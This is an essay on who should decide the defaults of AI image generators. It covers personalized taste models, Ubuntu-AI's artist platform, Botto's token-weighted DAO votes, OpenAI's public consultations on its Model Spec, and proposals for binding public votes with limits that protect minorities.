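A company can ask users for their preferences or try to infer them. Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) tested inference in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*. About 200 people used a slider to rate 5,077 generated pictures from "bad" to "excellent". They gave about 70,000 ratings in total, with 15 people rating each picture and each person rating 365 pictures on average.

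The researchers then trained software to predict how much a particular person would like a particular picture. The software uses the picture, the prompt, demographic details such as age, gender and nationality, and a set of numbers that represents the person's earlier ratings. For a new user, it uses their ratings of 15 pictures to find the five earlier participants with the most similar tastes, then blends those participants' numbers.

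To make a picture, a language model writes 20 versions of the user's prompt, an image model draws each one, and the software keeps the version with the highest predicted rating. The software repeats this up to five times without changing the image model.

Given two pictures that a new user had rated, the software picked the one the user had rated higher 66.3% of the time. The best existing system, which gives a picture the same score for everyone, was right 64.3% of the time. Much of what makes a person's ratings predictable is therefore taste they share with others. When the researchers ignored pairs with nearly equal ratings, the software's accuracy rose to almost 80%.

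The software did much worse on pairs where two people had opposite favourites. It was right 61% of the time for people whose ratings it had trained on and 55% for new users, compared with 50% for guessing. Maerten and colleagues acknowledge that strong disagreements remain difficult. This is a serious weakness, because a shared default works just as well when people agree, so personal settings are most useful when they disagree.

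The researchers also showed six people, whose ratings were already in the training data, pictures tuned to their own taste, pictures tuned to someone else's and untouched pictures. Pictures tuned to the viewer scored 1065 on the Elo scale, pictures tuned to another person 1038, and untouched pictures 1016. The 27-point gap between the first two corresponds to viewers preferring the pictures tuned to their own taste in about 54% of comparisons. Tuning to another person's taste produced nearly half as much improvement over the untouched pictures as tuning to the viewer's own.

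Participants were also judging looks. They didn't say whether a nurse should be a man, and the researchers had removed harmful pictures beforehand. A person may like pictures of young, slim nurses and still believe that a generator should show a wider range. Software that follows ratings would reflect only what that person likes to look at.

### What tracking costs the user

To infer someone's taste, a company has to keep a history of their reactions, and this system also used demographic details. A setting the user chooses openly can reveal much less, and for the nurse pictures the company would need to store only one number.

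Tracking users' preferences can also narrow what they see. When Maerten and colleagues repeated the tuning for the same user, the results were very similar. One user's prompt described houseplants against concrete walls, and both runs added a mystical forest. The researchers treat this consistency as evidence that the software found a real preference. That seems reasonable, but it also means the user would keep getting images with a mystical forest.

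A mild preference can grow if the software keeps learning from its own pictures. Suppose it starts with equal numbers of male and female nurses, and a user who compares one of each picks the woman 60% of the time. If the software multiplies the odds of showing a woman by 1.5 after each batch, 88% of the nurses will be women after five batches and 98% after ten, even though the user never asked for that. A company could prevent this by reserving some pictures for variety, but someone would have to decide how many.

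### Pictures that other people see

Even a perfect system of personal settings would give no say to people who see the pictures but didn't make them. Suppose 99 people choose an even split of male and female nurses, and each make ten pictures that they keep private. An advertising agency leaves its setting at 2% men and makes 10,000 pictures for posters and websites. Although 99% of users chose an even split, men make up only about 6% of the nurses in all these pictures, and 2% in the ones the public sees.

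People who walk past the posters have no setting to change. They have a stake in the overall mix of pictures around them, which no individual user controls.

The problem is worse when the picture shows a real person. The people who had Grok undress women in photographs got the images they wanted, and a more accurate record of their preferences would only have helped them get more. Personal settings therefore need limits that protect people other than the user, and users can't set those limits themselves.

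### Ubuntu-AI and the artists who supply the pictures

The third design gives a community its own model. Ubuntu-AI, one of the ten projects that OpenAI funded in 2023, set out to do this with African artists. According to Stamps School of Art & Design's *Ubuntu-AI*, OpenAI had asked for public deliberation on policy, such as which questions a model should refuse. Ron Eglash and Audrey Bennett of the University of Michigan proposed to work on ownership and payment instead, and OpenAI agreed.

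*Ubuntu-AI* (Nayebare, Eglash and colleagues, 2023) describes a double bind in which artists become invisible in what AI produces if they keep their work out of training data, but lose control of the work if they allow its use. On the Ubuntu-AI platform, artists upload a picture of their work and explain how and why they made it. Local organizations, such as textile guilds and artists' associations, vouch for the artists. Visitors can follow a link to buy the work or contact the artist about a licence, for example to use a basket pattern in a building design.

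Moats and Ganguly describe a more ambitious plan for an image generator that would train only on work whose makers had consented, and would link each output to the artists it drew on so that users could credit or pay them. The published demonstrations are simpler. In one test, the team combined a photograph of a partner in Detroit with a licensed artwork to make a portrait in the artist's style. Crediting the artist is easy here because the user picks the artwork. A model trained on thousands of works blends them, and neither the team's report nor the school's article describes a working method for separating them.

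By September 2023, the team had paid artists more than $40,000 from OpenAI's grant, not from licence sales. According to the school's later article, the project had 400 contributors in seven African countries. If they had shared that money equally, each would have received about $100. The team then got university funding to connect the platform with Detroit, where six artisans and six students would work with African artists on products for 3D printers and laser cutters. Artists also tried a prototype that suggests products they could make from fabric scraps.

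The project made less progress on self-government. In 2023, contributors could only comment on each other's work. The team planned to add forums and deliberation software, and eventually to hand over ownership and governance. Neither account reports that the handover happened. Ubuntu-AI is good evidence that artists will contribute to a collection that pays and credits them, but not that a community can run an image model.

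The Detroit portrait also raises a question about who belongs to the community. The artist's style drew on traditional Ethiopian art, but Ethiopia isn't among the seven countries listed. A licence from one artist settles what the user owes that artist, but not whether other people who share the tradition should have a say.

### A right to AI in cities

A city is a larger community with an existing government. In the 2026 dissertation that includes the Montréal fine-tuning project, Mushkani argues that residents should have a "Right to AI" when software influences how a city sees and designs its public spaces. Under this proposal, cities would treat such software as public infrastructure, like streets.

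The dissertation lists six minimum entitlements. Residents should receive notice that a system is in use, have real power in decisions about it, and get documentation they can understand. They should also be able to contest its results, see their differing views represented, and contribute data without exploitation. Cities would write requirements into their purchasing contracts, including access for auditors and dates for reconsidering the system. Small deliberative groups would help oversee the system and record disagreements.

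This would give residents influence over the pictures planners use to present a new park, but would have less effect on the pictures residents make at home with a commercial generator.

The dissertation's own evidence suggests that a city would still have to deal with disagreement. In one study, 12 people judged pictures of 20 Montréal streets, and in another, 28 residents rated and ranked street pictures, partly in small groups. Participants agreed more about some easily visible qualities than about whether a street was inclusive. Discussion brought them closer on some criteria but left other differences. Both groups were small, but a whole city is unlikely to agree more. A community with its own model therefore still needs a way to make decisions that some members will oppose.

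### Botto, where token holders pick the art

Every week, Botto's community votes on which of its image generator's pictures to auction as an NFT, a blockchain record of ownership. A DAO governs the art project, which has earned millions from sales, according to Weiss (2026) in *Crypto’s most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*.

Voters see only a small part of what Botto makes. It generates up to 70,000 pictures a week, and a "taste model" trained on earlier votes picks 350 of them, according to Yu and Wohl's *Who Chooses the Artwork?* (2026). In 2022, the model picked 350 from about 4,000, so the share that voters see has fallen from about one new picture in 11 to as few as one in 200. Every thirteenth week, the vote pauses and the taste model also picks the winner.

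Botto's *Voting Points (VP)* gives the current rules. Members who stake Botto's cryptocurrency, BOTTO, for a full round receive one voting point per token. Anyone else can log in and get 100 free points. Unused points expire when the round ends. The new pictures join a pool of 1,050, and after each round the winner goes to auction and the 349 pictures with the fewest points drop out. In May 2026, members voted on cutting the pool to 512. MannyBotto's *BIP-98* (2026) shows that 71.9% of the tokens cast were in favour with about five hours of voting left.

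Botto counts the same votes in two ways. The DAO adds up points to choose which picture to sell, so a person with 100,000 staked tokens has about as much influence as 1,000 people with free points. According to Botto's voter guidance, all votes count equally in training, regardless of how many points people spend. Yu and Wohl say more cautiously that the design avoids giving one voter excessive influence. Under either description, a member with many tokens has more influence over the weekly sale than over what the model learns.

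Some members wanted to limit that power. *BIP-95* (MannyBotto, 2026) proposed that no account could spend more than 100,000 points on one picture in a round. Botto's forum version warned that a large holder could "effectively decide the weekly mint regardless of broader community preference". The proposal lost by 2.12 million tokens to 1.29 million. Votes on Botto's rules are also weighted by staked tokens, so large holders could help decide whether to limit themselves. Because the published totals count tokens, we can't tell whether most voters supported the cap.

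In June, the DAO approved a different remedy. Once the developers have built the feature, anyone with at least 10,000 staked tokens will be able to set up a pool of points for other people to vote with. In *BIP-100*, MannyBotto admits that people can buy governance power in the current system and hopes that pools will spread it. Pools could bring in art schools and other groups, but the large holder who sets one up decides who may join and can keep part of the rewards.

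The same proposal aims for 500 new participants and twice as many weekly voters after the first phase, then 1,000 new participants and three times as many weekly voters after the second. These targets suggest an average starting turnout of about 500 voters a week, if all the growth comes from newcomers who vote every week. If some newcomers voted less often, the starting figure would be lower. In *Botto*, Klingeman, Hudson and Epstein reported in 2022 that more than 3,000 people had evaluated Botto's pictures, though they may have been counting everyone who had ever taken part.

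Turnout in votes on Botto's rules varies widely. Holders voted with about 3.4 million tokens on the cap and 3 million on pools, compared with 13.1 million in an earlier vote on how to divide revenue (*BIP-78*). All three votes easily met the quorum of 500,000 tokens.

Nobody cast a token against the pools. In May, nobody opposed a test in which the taste model picks its own winner from the 20 leading pictures each week and publishes a reason. The voters' choice still goes to auction during the test, but MannyBotto says in *BIP-96* that a proposal to make the change official will follow if members like the results. Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier (2026), in *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance*, found that such lopsided votes were common across 127,281 proposals.

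In a critique on Botto's forum, the research project INCA calls the DAO a "functional plutocracy" and describes the weekly vote as unpaid work to train the model. The plutocracy charge fits the rules well. The charge of unpaid work is only partly right, because 40% of revenue goes to voters in proportion to the points they spend, though people who vote with only their free points get no share.

Botto's rules may be acceptable for choosing art, because the voters joined voluntarily and a poor choice does little harm to anyone else. A rule that let the largest investor decide how a generator depicts disabled people would be much harder to defend. Outsiders also can't inspect the weekly art votes, so they have to trust the organizers' count.

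### Five decisions and the people they affect

A company doesn't have to use the same design for everything. Sorting decisions by who bears the effects gives different answers for different kinds of picture:

| Decision | Who bears the effects | Design that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Art style | Mostly the user, but also any artist whose work the picture imitates | Personal settings |
| Skin tone in an unspecified prompt | Everyone who sees the pictures, especially members of groups that rarely appear | A shared default |
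| A historical scene | Viewers who may take it for a record, and descendants of the people shown | A shared default |
| A real person's likeness | The person shown | A shared limit that only this person can lift |
| A sacred figure | Believers, who may disagree with each other, and people who want to study or mock the religion | A community model for the community's own use, and shared limits elsewhere |

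Whether a picture of a harbour looks like a watercolour or a photograph matters mainly to the person who asked for it. If the software produces the wrong style, that person can ask again. For requests to imitate a particular artist, however, a licence like those on Ubuntu-AI would be more suitable than a user's preference.

Users who specify a skin tone should get it. When they don't specify one, the company can't know whether the picture will stay on a phone or end up on a poster, so there is a good case for a default that the public has chosen. Users could still change that default in their own settings. Inferring the setting from their history would be worse, because the company would be guessing which skin tones someone likes to look at.

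Personal settings would be particularly harmful for pictures of history. Two people who disagree about the past could each get pictures that confirm what they believe. A vote can't establish who was present at an event, so the shared default should follow the historical evidence. The public could decide what a generator should do when there isn't enough evidence, and how clearly it should label a scene that someone has deliberately recast, perhaps for a play.

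Neither the user's wishes nor a majority vote should replace a real person's consent to the use of their likeness. The public can decide on the general rule and leave each case to the person shown. But it also has to decide on exceptions, such as satire, since few politicians would consent to being satirized.

Sacred figures are the hardest of the five. Some believers object to any picture of a figure that others paint freely. A congregation could set its own rules for a model it runs for its lessons, but this wouldn't protect its members from pictures that other people make. If every religious group could set limits for a general generator, the strictest group would decide for everyone. One compromise would be for the generator to show sacred figures only when a user asks for them and to refuse pictures that incite hatred of believers, though this wouldn't satisfy people who think nobody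 should make pictures of these figures.

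## Whether a public decision binds the company, and whether it should

Suppose a public panel votes that an image generator should show sacred figures only when a user asks for them. The company could carry out the decision, refuse and publish its reasons, or say nothing. Its choices depend on what it promised before the vote and what the law requires.

A vote for 14 male nurses in every 100 pictures would leave the company with different duties under four arrangements:

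| Arrangement | What the company owes the voters | What the company still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Nothing beyond having asked | The question and the outcome |
| Published response | A public answer, with reasons if it refuses | The question and the outcome |
| Binding decision | A generator that shows about 14 | The question |
| Control of the agenda | A generator that shows about 14, and a vote on whatever the public raises next | The technical means |

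Requiring a company to publish a response goes further than consultation. The company can still refuse, but it has to refuse openly, so journalists and the people who voted can judge its reasons. Agenda control gives the public more than a choice of topics, because people who are free to define the problem might decide that they don't need AI in their community at all, as Moats and Ganguly point out. None of the ballots in the InclusiveAI experiments offered that option.

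*Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (Ovadya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework for judging how democratically an organization makes its decisions in a given domain. The framework is meant to help companies set milestones and help outside evaluators hold them to account. Judging one domain at a time is useful for image generators, because a company could let users vote on art styles, keep every decision about real people's likenesses to itself, and advertise the whole product as democratic.

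Most real cases are consultations. InclusiveAI ended with a non-binding vote, and some participants doubted that developers would act on it. Ovadya and colleagues name Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI as promising pilots. In the latter, Huang and colleagues trained a model on the public's rules, which goes further than most consultations but doesn't oblige the company to do it again. Botto's members make a binding decision when they choose which picture to auction, although their voting power depends on how many tokens they hold. No large company seems to have given the public a binding vote on its image generator's defaults.

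### Ten teams and $100,000 each

OpenAI has the longest record of asking the public about its models' behaviour, though it has asked mostly about text. In 2023 its Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to design and test methods of public participation. OpenAI wanted the methods to work online and be able to scale, and each experiment had to include at least 500 people. It defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates, and decides an outcome through a transparent procedure.

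OpenAI said the results would not be binding for now. Its call for proposals cited a paper on "participation washing", the use of narrow forms of participation to hold off regulation. Marci Harris of the civic technology organization PopVox argued that an exercise can't be democratic if nothing is at stake, and called such exercises "market research".

That objection fairly describes what the company owed the participants, but it is a little harsh on the pilots. A team that doesn't yet know whether its voting software works has good reason not to let the first result change a product that millions of people use. The objection gets stronger with each new round that doesn't bind the company.

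Moats and Ganguly interviewed members of four teams and exchanged emails with two more. Most were happy with the programme and said OpenAI hadn't tried to steer their work. But many had the impression that the company wasn't very interested in the results, and some suspected that it already had a plan. OpenAI later invited some of the teams to collaborate.

### Six criticisms of the programme

Moats and Ganguly identify six assumptions that lay behind OpenAI's call and that most of the teams shared. One was that participation must scale, which led the teams towards online voting and away from discussions like the one with teachers in Kolkata. The best argument for scale is that a handful of teachers can reveal a problem but can't show how common it is. Moats and Ganguly largely accept this, since they deny that anyone has to choose between careful and large-scale methods. One team, Common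 Ground, put people into video calls of three or four with an AI facilitator, and an organizer could run hundreds of these calls at once.

They also object that the programme focused on governing a single general-purpose model, when communities might prefer small models built for their own tasks. Ubuntu-AI took that approach. For pictures, however, the general-purpose products matter most because their defaults reach the most viewers. A textile guild with its own excellent generator would still see pictures from other companies' generators on posters around town.

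One form of participation probably does not suit everyone. Public hearings on nuclear power in 1970s Britain required certain kinds of evidence, which sidelined activists who wanted to argue about cost instead of safety. Moats and Ganguly ask whether a procedure designed for text would work for images. There is good reason to doubt it, because a voter can judge one written answer by reading it but needs to see about 100 pictures to judge an image generator's default. A fixed procedure does, however, stop a company from picking whichever method seems likely to produce the answer it wants.

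Their fourth criticism is of the preference for abstract principles. Carl Miller, who worked on a project called Recursive Public, told them that principles were a good place to start a discussion but a poor basis for policy. The counterargument is that a list of cases is never complete, and a principle at least gives the developer something to apply to a request nobody foresaw. A company probably needs both principles and cases, with the cases showing what voters meant by the principles.

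The programme also favoured consensus. Recursive Public instead used language models to group statements by theme, so that readers could see the range of opinion. Knowing where the public disagrees would help OpenAI decide where to offer a setting and where to impose a default, even if, as the company could argue, a generator has to draw something when a user types "a nurse".

Moats and Ganguly question the demand for representative publics, because larger blocs can outvote small groups or organizers can ask those groups about the wrong concerns. They would sometimes prefer chosen representatives of a community with a stake in the result. The strongest argument for a representative sample is that people who lose can check how it was selected. If a company picks the spokespeople for disabled users, a disabled person who dislikes the outcome cannot tell whether different spokespeople would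 have changed it.

### What OpenAI asked in 2025

OpenAI's next exercises concerned its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), published in February, reported that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had informed some changes. *Collective alignment* (2025), published in August, gave a fuller account of a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of whom lived in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their answers in their own language.

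Each participant looked at 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible chatbot responses to each one, and explained the rankings, all without reading the Spec. OpenAI had chosen the prompts and generated the responses. It then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same responses according to the Spec, and compared the model's rankings with the participants'.

They agreed about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of responses, random guessing would score 50%. The agreement is more impressive because the prompts concerned matters on which people could reasonably differ. But OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from how well the written rules match what people want.

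The disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. At least the first two are also major subjects of dispute about images. High agreement on whether a chatbot should admit uncertainty is weak evidence that people would agree with a company's rules on nudity or political satire.

### From the answers to the rules

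OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into changes. In one, a model looked for patterns, proposed new wording, and kept the proposals that brought its rankings closer to the participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the answers and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed a point about indirect suicidal intent that the automated method missed, but the company says the researcher-led method will not work as the number of participants grows.

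OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, product plans and risks that the survey couldn't reveal. The company adopted some, deferred others, and set some aside for reasons of principle or practicality. It didn't show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognized their own views in them.

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), an AI vendor's summary, describes what OpenAI decided. OpenAI clarified that its models may produce political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic. Despite substantial support among participants, it declined to allow more political content tailored to particular people, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It deferred a popular proposal to allow erotica for consenting adults until it had done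 more research and product work.

OpenAI defines a clarification as a change of wording where the participants' wishes already fit the Spec's principles, so the clarification on political content altered the text without overruling the company. In the two cases where many participants wanted something that OpenAI did not, OpenAI's view prevailed. Because OpenAI published its reasons, the exercise came closer to a published response than the 2023 programme did, although the company had no duty to answer every proposal.

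The refusal on political targeting may well have been right. Someone ranking four answers to one prompt isn't thinking about what happens when a campaign sends a million different versions. But OpenAI could have explained that risk to participants and asked them again. A second round would have been practical, since 685 of the original participants returned for a follow-up study that OpenAI reported a few months later.

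### The 2026 sequel

That study appears in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), also from OpenAI. In the original survey, participants rated criteria for a good response from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. The researchers used language models to remove unclear and irrelevant items, which left about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. They published the full set, with its contradictions, and a shorter version with up to four popular and compatible criteria for each prompt.

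On a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, one participant wanted no moral or religious commentary, while another wanted the Islamic context. The full set includes both criteria, but the short set omits them. The researchers say the short set often reflects participants' dominant views.

To score a response on the full set, they multiply each satisfied criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it:

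contribution = average rating × n^(1/4)

They then add up the contributions and divide by the highest possible total. The root gives widely rated criteria more weight, but with diminishing returns. A criterion that 16 people rated 8 contributes 8 × 2 = 16, while one that a single person rated 8 contributes 8.

This has a side effect on who controls the agenda. Participants never saw each other's additions, so only the person who added a criterion rated it, while OpenAI's ready-made criteria could collect many ratings. With 16 raters, a ready-made criterion counts twice as much as an equally valued one that a participant added. The formula can't account for whether the other 15 people would have supported the new idea or hated it.

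In the follow-up study, 982 participants, 297 of them newcomers, ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. Individual participants preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time, while the scores agreed with the group's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. Criteria like these can therefore predict the crowd's average choice fairly well, but an individual's choice only slightly better than chance.

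Outsiders can use the published criteria to check OpenAI's models, which is their main benefit for public control, but the criteria don't bind the company. Hitzig and colleagues state that the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's, and that a higher score isn't always better.

Neither the survey nor its sequel asked about generated pictures. The method could be used for them if participants judged sets of pictures instead of single responses. A participant might then write "show some nurses who are men", and other participants could rate that suggestion before the company calculated any scores.

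According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), anyone at the company can propose a change to the spec, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. Public feedback is one source of changes, alongside internal problems, new policies and new products. OpenAI says that many changes have come from the public, but members of the public have no vote on whether to adopt them.

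### Do the companies need a mandate?

The basic argument for binding decisions is that an image generator's defaults affect people outside the company, including patients, job applicants and people who have never heard of it. In politics, we expect those who make rules for others to have some authority from them, and nobody elected a company's policy staff. OpenAI writes that no person or organization should decide alone how AI ought to treat everyone, but it is still deciding alone if its staff make the final choice after every consultation.

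An opponent could answer that companies don't need this kind of authority because they don't govern anyone. A newspaper's picture editor also decides which pictures of nurses readers see, and nobody thinks those choices need a public vote. Users who dislike a generator can try another one. Letting the public dictate a small studio's pictures would be an attack on free expression.

This objection holds for the small studio, and probably for Botto. It is weaker for a generator that supplies thousands of studios, newspapers and advertisers. Readers can see an editor's choices and complain about them, but they can't see that a hundred unrelated advertisements share a default. Switching products helps the user but does nothing for the nurse in the poster or the woman in the edited photograph. The case for public authority therefore grows with a generator's reach and with the share of its effects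 that falls on people who never chose it.

### What the polls say about wanting a say

Americans seem to doubt that the present arrangement serves them. In an April 2025 survey by the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025), 5% said that the people and organizations leading AI development represent their interests, 37% said they do not, and 54% said they didn't know enough to answer. *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in early 2026, 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats, told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI.

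A September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters addressed public authority more directly. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that voters in both parties wanted the public to have the final word on where AI goes, "not billionaires in Silicon Valley". Who Decides, a new advocacy group, sponsored the poll. Its founder, Alex Bores, is a New York politician who had just lost a congressional primary in which an AI industry group spent heavily against him.

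The result is believable but not very informative, because few people would choose billionaires over the public if offered only those two options. It also doesn't show whether someone who chose "the public" wants a law, a regulator, a citizens' panel or an online vote, or would accept a default they had voted against. Frazier (2026), introducing an interview in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, notes that polls give only broad indications of how people would judge different proposals.

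The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about. They may want the public to have the authority without wanting to spend an evening discussing how image generators should depict nurses. A paid panel chosen by lottery could satisfy both wishes, since everyone would have a chance of being selected but few people would have to do the work.

### Why not leave it to legislatures?

Voters can already bind companies by electing people who pass laws. Courts enforce those laws, and legislatures have procedures that let opponents object. A separate vote on image generators might duplicate this work at great expense, and would give extra influence to people with time for meetings. If a citizens' panel and a parliament disagreed, the parliament would have the better claim to speak for the country.

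This argument is persuasive for prohibitions. Lawmakers should decide whether it is illegal to undress someone in a photograph, because a company's users can't prosecute anyone. The argument is less persuasive for defaults, because a parliament can't debate the right mix of people for every profession, and a law that fixed the mix would soon be out of date. In the United States, such a law might also violate the First Amendment.

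State control over defaults could also be dangerous, because a government that can order a company to show more male nurses can also order it to stop showing an ethnic minority or an opposition leader. Anyone who proposes such control has to consider what the worst likely government would do with it.

Legislatures could instead make rules about the process. A law could require large providers to publish their defaults, put disputed ones to an independently chosen panel, and either follow the panel or explain their refusal by a deadline. The elected government would then guarantee the public a hearing without deciding what the generators depict. According to Moats and Ganguly, two of OpenAI's ten teams, Common Ground and Recursive Public, considered it important that participation could inform government regulation as well as a company's own rules.

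### Can participation make things worse?

A company can use an impressive public consultation as cover, adopting the suggestions it already liked and telling regulators that the public has been heard. Moats and Ganguly raise the possibility that such exercises are tokenistic by design, though they say they don't doubt the good intentions of the people involved.

Even an honest consultation can shield a company from criticism. Suppose participants in a survey agree with 80% of a company's rules and the company rejects what they say about the rest. The company can truthfully advertise 80% agreement, even though it changed no rule it wanted to keep. A better test is whether the public has ever made the company do something it would otherwise have refused. OpenAI's 2025 exercise doesn't seem to pass this test, at least on the outcomes LLMBase reports.

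The objection that a company can take credit for listening without giving anything up applies more to non-binding consultations than to binding decisions, because a company that has to follow the result takes a risk. Control of the agenda matters as much as the duty to obey, since the company could still protect itself by asking only harmless questions. A binding vote on the style of picture frames, for example, would give it a democratic reputation while requiring almost nothing of it.

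### What experts know and voters don't

The dispute over expertise dates to the 1920s, when the American journalist Walter Lippmann argued that modern life was too complicated for citizens to have informed opinions on every public question. He thought the public should mostly support or oppose the people in charge and leave the details to specialists. The philosopher John Dewey replied that specialists who don't hear from the public will end up serving a few people's interests. He thought experts should establish the facts, and ordinary people should judge what those facts mean for their common concerns.

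Image generators offer evidence both for relying on engineers' expertise and for consulting the public. OpenAI's engineers found that filtering violent and sexual images out of the training data left a model drawing almost only male chief executives, which few voters would have predicted. But the engineers would probably have missed the unsafe stool that a Kenyan disability organization noticed in a picture of a teacher.

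Dewey's division of labour suits the nurse question fairly well. Statisticians can report that 86% of nurses in one country are women, and engineers can report what a change would cost, but voters can't infer from either fact whether pictures should copy the workforce. The division works less well when a technical setting contains a value judgement, as when an engineer chooses how far fine-tuning may move a model from its original behaviour. Voters can't choose that limit sensibly, but they can compare 100 pictures made with each of several settings and choose between them.

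Experts should also be able to stop a decision that would cause harm the voters didn't foresee. But if the company's staff can do this unconditionally, the decision is no longer binding. The staff could instead be allowed to delay a result, publish the evidence, and send the question back to the same panel for a final vote.

### Limits that no majority can remove

The most serious danger of a binding vote is that a majority may use it against a minority. In the vote on comic caricatures of a religious group that makes up 5% of the population, a representative panel of 1,000 would have 50 members from that group. Even if all 50 opposed the caricatures, they would need 451 of the other 950 members for a majority. Token rules could help if the other members cared little about the issue, but not if many of them enjoyed the insult.

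Constitutional democracies place some rights beyond an ordinary vote. The equivalent for an image generator would be a list of limits set before any ballot begins. The list should include bans on sexual images of children and on sexual images of real people who haven't consented. Voters could discuss how to enforce these limits but not whether to keep them.

Legal pictures that demean people are harder to cover, since members of a group often disagree about what demeans them. One possible limit is to require general rules. Voters who want to allow caricatures of one religion would then have to allow caricatures of every religion, including their own. This removes the easiest way to target a group, but it isn't enough. A general rule to "show the most common kind of person in each job" would still remove male nurses, female builders and every other minority within a job from images when the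 prompt doesn't specify who to show.

A company could set a minimum for each group, such as half its share of the profession. If 14% of nurses are men and 86% are women, at least 7 in 100 pictures must show a man and at least 43 must show a woman. Voters could then choose any number of men from 7 to 57. This range includes both the workforce figure and an even split, but 51 voters out of 100 could no longer set the number of men at zero.

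Someone still has to decide whether the floor is a half or a quarter, and which country's workforce to use. Critics can fairly say that setting such a limit moves the political choice to an earlier stage instead of removing it. The same is true of constitutional rights. The usual answer is to keep these limits few and hard to change, and to give disputes about them to a body that neither the voters nor the company controls.

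OpenAI already separates hard rules, which users can't override, from defaults, which they can. In the 2025 survey, it said that public input was less likely to change rules with higher authority. The structure resembles a constitution, but OpenAI can rewrite its hard rules whenever its staff approve. Constitutional rights protect people from the government as well as from each other, but a minority that relies on OpenAI's hard rules has no such protection from the company.

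### When rivals don't follow

A company that accepted binding votes might lose customers to one that didn't. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, analyse a similar problem in the race to build more powerful models. They propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

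Landemore and Tang compare the race among AI companies to a stag hunt, a problem from game theory. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, and everyone prefers a share of the stag to a hare. But a hunter who expects the others to leave will chase a hare, because a small meal is better than none. The hunters need assurance that the others will stay, rather than someone to force them. For AI companies, this means independent checks and a witness whom all sides trust. Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators can't provide this assurance if the companies hire them and set the standards.

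The comparison fits some decisions about images. Several companies might be willing to show a wider range of nurses if no competitor would mock them for it. A shared panel could give them a common default and a common defence, and an independent auditor could confirm that every company had adopted the default.

The stag hunt parable doesn't fit limits on sexual images of real people. A company that offers these images when its rivals refuse can gain subscribers, so knowing that its rivals will keep their promises won't stop it. This kind of limit needs a law with penalties.

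An assembly for the whole of humanity would also be an odd choice for setting the default image of a nurse, given how much the profession differs between countries. The more useful part of the proposal is the assembly's independence, which a national panel on image defaults could copy by having someone other than the company choose the members, pay them and write the questions.

### What a binding promise would need

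Even a company that sincerely promised to obey a vote could change its mind, as OpenAI has about earlier image policies. To bind itself, it would need to let someone else enforce the result, either by signing a contract with the body that runs the panel or by accepting a condition from a regulator.

The promise would also have to be specific enough for an auditor to tell whether the company had broken it. A promise to "improve the representation of nurses" is too vague. The company could instead promise that within 90 days, prompts for a nurse that don't specify gender will produce 14 men in every 100 pictures, which an auditor could test with 400 pictures. The contract should state how large a difference counts as a breach and what the company then has to do, which could include paying a fine toward the panel's next round.

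Every decision should have an end date, because both the models and the public will change. If a new default produces pictures that endanger people, the company's staff should be able to switch it off the same day, as Google did with Gemini's pictures of people. They would then have a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, to bring the problem back to the panel. If they missed the deadline, the panel's decision would take effect again, unless it breached one of the limits that no vote can remove.
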